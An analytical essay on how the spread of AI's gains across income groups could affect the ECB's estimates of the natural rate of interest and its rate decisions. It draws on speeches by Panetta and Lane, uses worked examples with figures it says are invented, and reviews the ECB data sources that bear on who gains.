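The distribution of AI's gains could affect interest rate decisions through the natural rate of interest, which Lane defined in July as the rate at which desired saving equals desired investment. Optimism about AI raises the natural rate because firms want to invest more and households see less reason to save. Uncertainty lowers it, and Lane included uncertainty about how the gains will be spread across regions and income groups. He also mentioned doubts about whether firms can finance their AI investment, which can lead them to hold more cash.

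A simple formula shows how these effects combine:

*change in r-star = (rise in desired investment − rise in desired saving) ÷ s,*

where s is the amount by which a one-point rise in the interest rate increases saving and reduces investment, taken together, as a percentage of GDP. Suppose s is 0.8 and AI raises desired investment by 0.8% of GDP. Both of these figures are invented. The two effects on saving come from the European surveys of what households would do with a lottery prize and of how much less uncertain households spend.

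| Change | Size, % of GDP | Effect on r-star, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Firms want to invest more in AI | 0.8 | +1.0 |
| 1% of national income moves from the poorest group to the richest | 0.17 more saving | −0.2 |
| Another tenth of households become uncertain and spend less | About 0.5 more saving | −0.6 |
| All three together | | +0.2 |

The shift of income between rich and poor has the smallest effect on r-star, even though the shift considered here, 1% of national income, is several times the change that Minniti and his co-authors attributed to AI in Europe before 2018. Fear has about three times as large an effect, although the survey figure used to estimate it is probably too high. A central bank studying AI's effect on r-star should therefore focus less on exact income shares than on how many people feel insecure.

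Mark-ups can lower r-star too. An agency that keeps its price at €100 while its costs fall has little reason to expand, since it would have to cut the price to find more customers. It invests less than a competitive firm would, and its profits go to owners who tend to save.

Adding up the rows assumes that the effects are independent. Panetta doubted this in July and pointed to a 2025 paper by the economist Łukasz Rachel that sets out a way to estimate the forces behind r-star together with their interactions. Ageing, for example, lowers r-star when people save for a longer retirement, but it can also leave firms short of the skills they need to adopt AI, which would weaken the investment boom that is raising r-star. Political fragmentation could also weaken the boom by cutting off access to chips or data.

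The effect also changes over time. Lane compared a case in which firms adopt AI slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all, with one in which AI speeds up innovation. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, the boost in the first case might last 15 years and leave incomes about 8% higher, after which growth and r-star return to where they began. In the second case, growth and r-star stay higher permanently. The two cases could look identical for the first 15 years, and Lane concluded that the net effect of AI on r-star remains uncertain.

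Simone Lenzu likewise argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Monetary Policy*, a 2026 New York Fed staff report, that AI may shift both potential output and r-star over the longer run. In the short run, he argued, AI can change how firms set prices and pass on their costs, so the same disturbance can produce a different rate of inflation even when the usual measures of spare capacity have not moved. In his July speech, Panetta gave the example of firms that use AI to follow costs and demand more closely. These firms may change their prices more often, and inflation would then react faster and more sharply to interest rates.

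This weakens the claim that inflation figures already contain everything a central bank needs. If a shop reprices its goods every week instead of every six months, a small increase in demand shows up in prices almost at once. A central bank that judges by past experience would think demand had risen a lot.

Panetta's own staff have worked on the same questions. The Bank of Italy has since published their paper, *The implications of AI for monetary policy* (Esposito, Guglielminetti and colleagues, 2026), which he described as forthcoming in July. The preliminary version that Ferrero presented in June starts from the idea that AI gives firms, households and policymakers richer and more timely signals, which they turn into decisions faster. If that is right, households may learn faster than Lane expects, and more of them may spend or save in advance.

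### Panetta's rule and his call for scenarios

Economists had trouble estimating r-star long before AI. At the beginning of 2025, ECB economists estimated the neutral deposit rate at 1.75% to 2.25%, not counting each model's margin of error. That half-point range is more than twice the effect of the income shift in the table. The chart of r-star estimates that Panetta showed in July 2026 stopped at the end of 2025.

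In Kyiv he explained why he puts actual demand, activity and inflation ahead of such estimates. In remarks quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, he said that the structure of the economy is changing fast and that unobservable variables are now particularly hard to estimate. He had already written in the Financial Times in March 2025 that the debate about r-star becomes less useful as interest rates approach neutral, so AI did not lead him to this view. Lane, too, ended his July speech by recommending that the ECB base its decisions on the data.

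A central bank can follow such a rule quite literally. In 2002 Orphanides and the economist John Williams studied rules that leave r-star out and tell the bank only how far to move from its present rate. A simple rule of this type is

*change in the interest rate = ½ × (inflation − target) + ½ × (growth − trend growth).*

With inflation at 3%, growth at 1% and trend growth at 1.2%, the rule gives a rate rise of 0.4 points. But if AI has lifted trend growth to 2%, it gives no rise. The bank no longer needs one number it cannot observe, but it now depends on another, trend growth, which AI makes uncertain for the same reasons. Panetta's version is looser than a formula, and it has to be, because a bank cannot judge whether "actual" demand is too high without some idea of capacity.

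This rule is in tension with the demand to know who benefits from AI. Panetta distrusts r-star because nobody can observe it, but the distribution of the gains affects inflation partly through what people expect to earn, which is nearly as hard to observe. And if central banks should rely mainly on current data, it is unclear how a view about future winners would help them.

His July speech offers a way to reconcile the two. He wanted central banks to keep their main forecasts but to use alternative scenarios more systematically, and to test each decision against different assumptions about energy, supply chains, productivity, financial conditions and expectations. He said the Governing Council had judged that its June rate rise looked reasonable across a range of scenarios. His July list did not include the distribution of income, but he in effect added it in his Kyiv speech.

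In an invented example, a central bank does not know which of Panetta's two paths the economy is on, and each half-point rise in its interest rate lowers inflation by 0.2 points after two years. The table shows how far inflation is from the 2% target at the end of those two years.

| Decision today | If AI mainly creates new tasks | If AI mainly automates | Larger miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut by half a point | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0.7 |
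| No change | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Raise by half a point | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Raise by one point | +0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A cautious bank that doesn't know who gains would raise its rate by half a point, because it would then miss by at most 0.3. If it did know, it could reduce the miss to 0.1 by raising the rate by a full point on the first path or leaving it unchanged on the second. But if it raised by a full point and was wrong about the path, it would miss by 0.5. The bank therefore does better to raise by half a point unless its information about who gains is fairly reliable.

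Distribution can therefore help a central bank choose its scenarios and interpret its data, even if it never appears in a formula for the interest rate. In a 2005 paper that Esposito and colleagues cite, the Swedish economist Lars Svensson defended this use of judgement, arguing that policymakers set better policy when they adjust their forecasts for things they know but their models leave out.

### What the ECB can measure

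The ECB has several regular sources that bear on who gains, though it designed none of them to study AI.

| Source | What it shows | Delay | Can it isolate AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional wealth accounts | Who owns shares, homes, deposits and debts | About five months after each quarter | No |
| Wage tracker | Pay growth in collective agreements | Looks several quarters ahead | No |
| Consumer Expectations Survey | What people expect to earn and spend, and whether they fear for their jobs | About a month | Partly, when it asks about AI |
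| Survey of firms' access to finance | Firms' sales, costs, hiring and expected prices | One to two months after each quarter | Partly, when it asks about AI |

The wealth accounts, which the ECB has published since January 2024, come closest to a record of who benefits. They show that the richest tenth of euro area households own more than half of all net wealth and the poorest half about 5%. To produce quarterly figures, statisticians combine up-to-date national totals with a household survey conducted only about every three years. When share prices rise, they assign the gain largely according to who owned shares at the time of the survey. If millions of people have since bought technology funds, the accounts will not show it until the next survey. The accounts also cover wealth, not income, so if a translator loses half her pay, the loss does not show up until she draws on her savings.

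The wage tracker, by contrast, covers future pay. Pay agreements often run for a year or more, so the ECB can add up what employers have already promised for the coming quarters. If AI were creating a lot of new work and unions were winning a share of the gains, early signs could appear here. But many of the people with the scarcest AI skills negotiate their own pay, and the tracker leaves out what firms pay on top of an agreement. It also misses jobs that firms never create. American firms reduced the employment of young people in exposed occupations while base pay barely changed. If European firms did the same, a wage tracker would not detect it.

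Slow hiring is hard to see in other data as well. A New York Fed survey found that firms were scaling back recruitment without planning mass layoffs, which The Next Web described as harder for a central bank to detect in real time. Workers who are laid off claim benefits within weeks, but a graduate who isn't hired may stay at university or take a job in a café, and the unemployment figures need not change.

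Central banks can measure people's fears about their jobs and finances more easily than shifts in income. Every month the ECB asks around 19,000 people in 11 countries about their finances, and it has already added questions on AI. Answers about job security and planned spending arrive long before any change in the labour share, and fear probably matters more for r-star than the income shift does. But people may not know why they feel insecure, especially when a war and AI are in the news together, as in spring 2026.

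Surveys of firms have a similar limit. A manager can report that the company uses AI and has stopped hiring, but not what it would have done without AI. To find out, economists need reliable records of similar firms with and without AI. Ropele and Tagliabracci linked a survey of Italian firms to administrative records for this purpose. Bank of Italy economists have also studied households directly in *Adoption and expected impact of Generative AI*. Such studies can come close to isolating AI's effect, but they take time. Ropele and Tagliabracci's adoption figures are for 2024, before firms had the AI agents of 2026.

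A central bank that looks two years ahead can tolerate data that arrive a few months late. A more serious problem is that the data don't separate the effects of AI from everything else, because the ECB would respond differently to saving caused by fear of AI than to saving caused by a war. After the ECB's annual forum in Sintra in July, The Next Web concluded that the data policymakers needed did not exist yet, and that they would have set the rates in question before it did. That is a fair description of the data on incomes but too gloomy about expectations, since the ECB could ask the same people each month whether AI has changed what they plan to spend.

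### After the speech

Panetta returned to the subject with a different emphasis within two weeks, on 2 October. He said that outside universities, public debate paid less attention to AI's social effects, especially on jobs, than to what it meant for sustainability, geopolitics and finance. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor quoted his warning that the transition would be painful if nobody managed it. At an event in Fiuggi on 19 November, he called for suitable policies and wider use of AI, and accepted that adapting could be costly for some firms and workers, according to Radiocor's *AI*.

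On the same day, his deputy Sergio Nicoletti Altimari spoke in Rome at a conference on inflation expectations. Nicoletti Altimari (2026) titled his speech *Che cosa deve sapere oggi la politica monetaria?* ("What does monetary policy need to know today?"), which is the question Panetta had raised in Kyiv.

At the autumn meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva was ambivalent about AI, while Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem was cautiously optimistic, according to Central Banking's *Georgieva* (2026). A month later, economists told Warsh that white-collar workers might experience a "China shock", Central Banking reported. The phrase refers to the surge of Chinese imports into the United States after 2001, which destroyed factory jobs in particular towns. Many of those towns took more than a decade to recover, if they recovered at all,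 but national employment figures barely showed the damage. A central bank that looked only at averages could miss a similar shock to office workers until those workers cut their spending.

It is hard to tell whether Panetta's argument has influenced the ECB. The bank publishes an account of each rate meeting about four weeks later, without naming the members who made each point. In October and November, Radiocor reported Panetta's remarks on jobs, the cost of adapting and the wider use of AI, but its reports do not connect the remarks to interest rates.

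Another of his deputies, Gianluca Trequattrini, said on 2 December that even in a favourable scenario, labour demand and supply in advanced economies would take 10 to 20 years to match again, and that people who lose their jobs now cannot wait for decades. Radiocor reported that he saw this as the main argument for training, active labour market policies and social protection, which are matters for governments. At its present pace of eight meetings a year, the Governing Council will hold 80 to 160 meetings on interest rates over the same period, and at each it will have to judge how worried those people are and how much they are spending.
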